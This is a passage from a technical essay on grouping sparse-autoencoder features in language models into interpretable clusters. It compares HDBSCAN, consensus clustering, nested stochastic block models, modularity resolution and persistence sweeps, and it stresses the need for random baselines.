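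The forum post *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* applied HDBSCAN to SAE decoder directions in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. One cluster in GPT-2 contained 17 features for compass directions, such as "northern" and "West". Another contained features for the days of the week and one for "Yesterday", and a two-dimensional plot of this cluster showed the curved arrangement that Engels and colleagues had found. In a cluster about cooking, the automatic descriptions of some features mentioned only punctuation, and their link to cooking was clear only from the cluster as a whole.

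HDBSCAN labelled more than 90% of the features in every Gemma layer as noise. In GPT-2, it assigned at most about 35% of features to clusters, and reached that share in only one layer. It can also label related features as noise if they lie in a sparse region, so a noise label doesn't show that a feature is unrelated to others. The team set a minimum cluster size of 3 and, in at least one set of results, stopped clusters from splitting below a distance of 0.3. If this is a cosine distance, the setting amounts to a fixed cutoff at a cosine similarity of 0.7.

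The post includes no comparison with random or shuffled directions. Chance can't plausibly explain a cluster of 17 compass features. But the cluster numbers in one layer go up to at least 1,296, so clusters there average at most about seven features. Clustering random vectors with the same spread, using the same settings, would show how many clusters of three or four features to expect by chance.

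### Consensus clustering

Louvain and similar algorithms can divide the same graph differently on each run. Consensus clustering combines the runs. For each pair of features, the analyst records the share of runs that put them in the same group. The analyst then uses these shares as edge weights in a new graph, runs the algorithm again on that graph, and repeats the process until every run gives the same division. *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) explains that the new graph has clearer groups than the original, so the runs vary less each time.

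*Consensus clustering in complex networks* (2012) tested the approach with six algorithms on the neural network of *C. elegans*. The consensus divisions became steadily more stable as the number of runs increased. The procedure has its own threshold, τ, which removes pairs that were rarely grouped together.

A stable consensus can still be wrong, because two families that modularity merges on every run have a cᵢⱼ of 1. Nor does the final division show how much the original runs disagreed, as *Community membership consistency applied to corporate board interlock networks* (2020) notes. It therefore scores each pair in the first round:

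sᵢⱼ = 2 · |cᵢⱼ − 0.5|

The score is 1 if two features share a cluster in every run or in none, and 0 if they share one in half of the runs. A feature with many low scores, as Sunday might have, has no clear cluster, and assigning it to one would hide this.

Consensus over random seeds tests only whether the clusters depend on randomness in the search algorithm. The analyst can also vary γ, the cutoff or the sample of documents between runs to test whether the clusters depend on those choices.

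### Choosing the number of groups by description length

The methods so far leave it to the analyst to decide which scales matter. A statistical approach fits a stochastic block model, the random graph with planted groups, and chooses the number of groups that gives the shortest description of the data. The description has two parts:

Σ = L + S

L is the number of bits needed to describe the groups and how many edges run between each pair of groups. S is the number of bits needed to pick out the actual graph from all graphs with those edge counts. Adding groups lowers S but raises L. In a random graph, extra groups add more bits to L than they remove from S, so the method returns a single group.

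With B groups, a simple version of the model requires B(B + 1)/2 edge counts. *Local network growth* (2026) estimates that encoding them takes about ½B² log₂ m bits, which grows so fast with B that using many small groups takes too many bits. Peixoto (2013), in *Hierarchical block structures and high-resolution model selection in large networks*, showed that the smallest detectable groups then have a size on the order of √n, much like modularity's limit.

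Peixoto's nested model avoids most of this problem. The groups and the edge counts between them form a smaller graph, which the model describes with another block model, and so on until one group remains. The smallest detectable group size then grows only as ln n.

Suppose that 16,384 features form 819 families of 20, and that each feature has ten edges in its own family and none outside. Applying Peixoto's formulas, with each higher level merging groups in pairs, gives these approximate lengths:

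| Division | Flat model | Nested model |
|---|---|---|
| One group for everything | 993,000 bits | 993,000 bits |
| Four families per group | 557,000 bits | 494,000 bits |
| One family per group | 620,000 bits | 370,000 bits |

The flat model merges families that connected components would separate immediately. The nested model finds all 819 families. It would also separate two cliques the size of a weekday cluster, because in a dictionary of this size each clique needs only about ten internal edges to be kept apart, however many edges the rest of the graph has.

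Finding only one group doesn't prove that there are no families. The description-length methods in Peixoto's analysis detect no groups when the mean degree is below 2, even if the groups are completely separate. An algorithm that already knew the number of groups could begin to detect them at a mean degree of 1. A graph thresholded near its percolation transition may therefore be too sparse for description-length methods.

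### Scoring divisions or inferring groups

Peixoto (2021) argues that researchers should generally prefer inference to scores such as modularity. A score describes a given graph, while inference is a way to work out which process could have produced the graph and whether randomness is enough to explain it. In one example, a random network appears to have 13 communities, but inference finds only one group. Peixoto's test is that researchers need inference when their conclusions would lose their value if the graph turned out to be completely random. This test clearly applies to studies that interpret feature clusters as parts of a model's organization.

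One reply is that the two approaches are closer than they look. Newman (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, proved that maximizing modularity is equivalent to fitting a restricted block model by maximum likelihood, if γ has the right value. In this restricted model, all groups have the same relative density ω_in inside, and all pairs of groups have the same relative density ω_out between them. Both are relative to the number of edges expected from the nodes' degrees. The correct γ is

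γ = (ω_in − ω_out) / (ln ω_in − ln ω_out)

For the six features at a cutoff of 0.4, ω_in is 12/7 and ω_out is 2/7, so γ should be about 0.80. The default of 1 is close enough to give the same groups. But in a dictionary with 819 equal families and 60% of the edges inside them, γ should be about 69, so using the default means fitting the wrong model.

Since the densities are unknown, Newman suggests starting with γ = 1, finding the groups, estimating the densities from them, and repeating with the γ calculated from those densities. This never took more than ten rounds in the cases he examined. The estimates of γ ranged from 0.59 for a network of dolphins to 3.63 for one of student emails.

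The proof also shows that modularity treats all groups as statistically alike and favors groups of similar size. Newman expects more general methods to do better when this assumption is wrong. *Constraints on Meso-Scale Structure in Complex Networks* (2024) removes the assumption by allowing a different reference density for each pair of groups, which makes a generalized modularity identical to the likelihood of the full block model.

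However, a high likelihood is not evidence that the groups exist. In a random graph, the first round of Newman's procedure already finds groups with more internal edges than expected, and it then computes the next γ from those groups. The description length adds a test of whether there are any groups at all, which Newman's procedure lacks. Peixoto lists the claim that modularity and inference are equivalent among the myths of the field.

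A second defence applies to graphs that do have groups. *The stochastic block model has the overlap graph property for modularity* (2026) proves that in block-model graphs, divisions with nearly the best modularity are close to the planted division if they have the same number of groups. In that case, the many near-optimal divisions that Good and colleagues worried about are harmless. But an analyst of a feature dictionary doesn't know the number of groups, or whether a block model applies.

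*The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (2016) defends using several definitions of community, because networks formed by different processes need not follow the same structural principles. This is a fair objection to using one model everywhere, but the criticism that a method should be able to return no groups still applies under any definition.

### Text units as levels

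Winnicki and colleagues instead organize features at several levels by linking biology features that occur together in the same sentence, paragraph, subchapter or chapter of a textbook. This changes the edges, whereas sweeping γ changes only the size of the groups.

They compared the resulting groups with the textbook's chapters:

| Text unit | Share of edge weight within a chapter | Alignment with subchapters |
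|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Paragraph | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Subchapter | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Chapter | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The first two rows are similar, so the match with the textbook doesn't depend on choosing sentences over paragraphs. But the scores don't show whether the same groups of features persist.

The team reports no shuffled or random baseline. The chapters are also not an independent test, because the filter favors features that concentrate in particular chapters or subchapters. Shuffling each feature's activations within chapters, like the within-document shuffle described earlier, would show how much of the 0.87 comes from shared topics alone.

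Their paper also includes a tree of concepts that the team built from the features' written descriptions. The tree shows how those descriptions relate, so it can help a reader navigate the graph but is not evidence of a hierarchy in the model.

### Features along a curve

Some sets of features have no correct division into smaller groups. For example, the 100 features in the earlier circle are evenly spaced and each has an edge to its two neighbours, so any division of the circle into arcs is arbitrary.

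In the constant Potts model, lowering γ makes the arcs grow one feature at a time. Arcs of ten features are optimal only for γ between 0.018 and 0.022, a 1.2-fold range, while the five-node cliques are optimal over a 25-fold range. No arc size stays optimal over a wide range of γ, which correctly suggests that the arcs aren't natural groups.

Markov stability behaves similarly. A random walker on a circle takes four times as long to travel twice as far, so the best arcs lengthen steadily with time. If the circle has few edges to the rest of the dictionary, the whole circle can then form a long plateau. *Markov dynamics as a zooming lens for multiscale community detection* (2011) calls the opposite error a field-of-view limit, where methods that consider only one step can break up large groups that do not resemble cliques.

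HDBSCAN would probably keep an isolated circle together, because single linkage follows a chain of neighbours. Chaining helps here, although it is usually a weakness. If the spacing is uneven, HDBSCAN may split the circle at the widest gaps, which may or may not be meaningful.

Consensus clustering measures how often two features share a cluster across many runs, which can reveal that the features form a continuum. Suppose each run cuts the circle into arcs of ten features, starting at a random point. Neighbours then share a cluster in 90% of runs, features five steps apart in 50%, and features ten steps apart in none. This gradual decline indicates a curve, whereas separate groups would give frequencies near 0% or 100%. Running the algorithm again on these frequencies may still produce a single division with sharp borders, which hides the continuum.

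The block model's result depends on the cutoff. When each feature has edges to two neighbours, Peixoto's formulas give a shorter description for one group than for two or ten arcs. At a lower cutoff, where each feature has edges to the ten nearest features on each side, one group takes about 3,600 bits and ten arcs take about 1,900. The method would therefore report groups with strong statistical support, although moving every border by one feature gives exactly the same description length. It correctly rejects a random graph but wrongly accepts separate groups, because a block model cannot represent a curve.

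### Groups inside groups

A hierarchy can have several correct divisions. If a "math" feature splits into families for algebra and geometry, one division should separate the two families and another should combine them. A sweep can show both. *Urban Analytics* (2017) used Markov stability on an artificial graph with natural levels of 5 and 25 groups, and the longest plateaus matched those levels. Traag and colleagues planted groups of 10 to 50 nodes inside groups of 50 to 300, and the constant Potts model recovered both levels well, again with γ calculated from the known answer.

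HDBSCAN's final clusters cannot overlap, so its final list cannot contain both the union and the two families. The tree from step 4 contains both, so it is worth keeping. The nested block model returns several levels, but it merges groups with similar patterns of edges, and those groups may be unrelated in meaning. If a hierarchy has many closely spaced levels, each may have only a short plateau, and together the plateaus can look like a curve.

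A long plateau is therefore evidence that a group is real, but not proof. The pairs in the ring of cliques have a plateau even though they are arbitrary. A plateau's apparent length also depends on whether the analyst plots γ on a linear or a logarithmic scale. The two extremes, one group for everything and one group per feature, can have longer plateaus than any grouping in between.

The sweep's results need to be compared with results from data without clusters. An analyst could run the same sweep on 100 sets of random vectors with the same spread as the dictionary and record the range of γ over which the most persistent groups of about seven vectors last. If none of these groups lasts through more than a twofold change in γ and the weekday group lasts through a twentyfold change, the uneven spread of the directions does not explain the weekday group's persistence. A group of near-duplicates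 of a single "Monday" feature could still pass this test.
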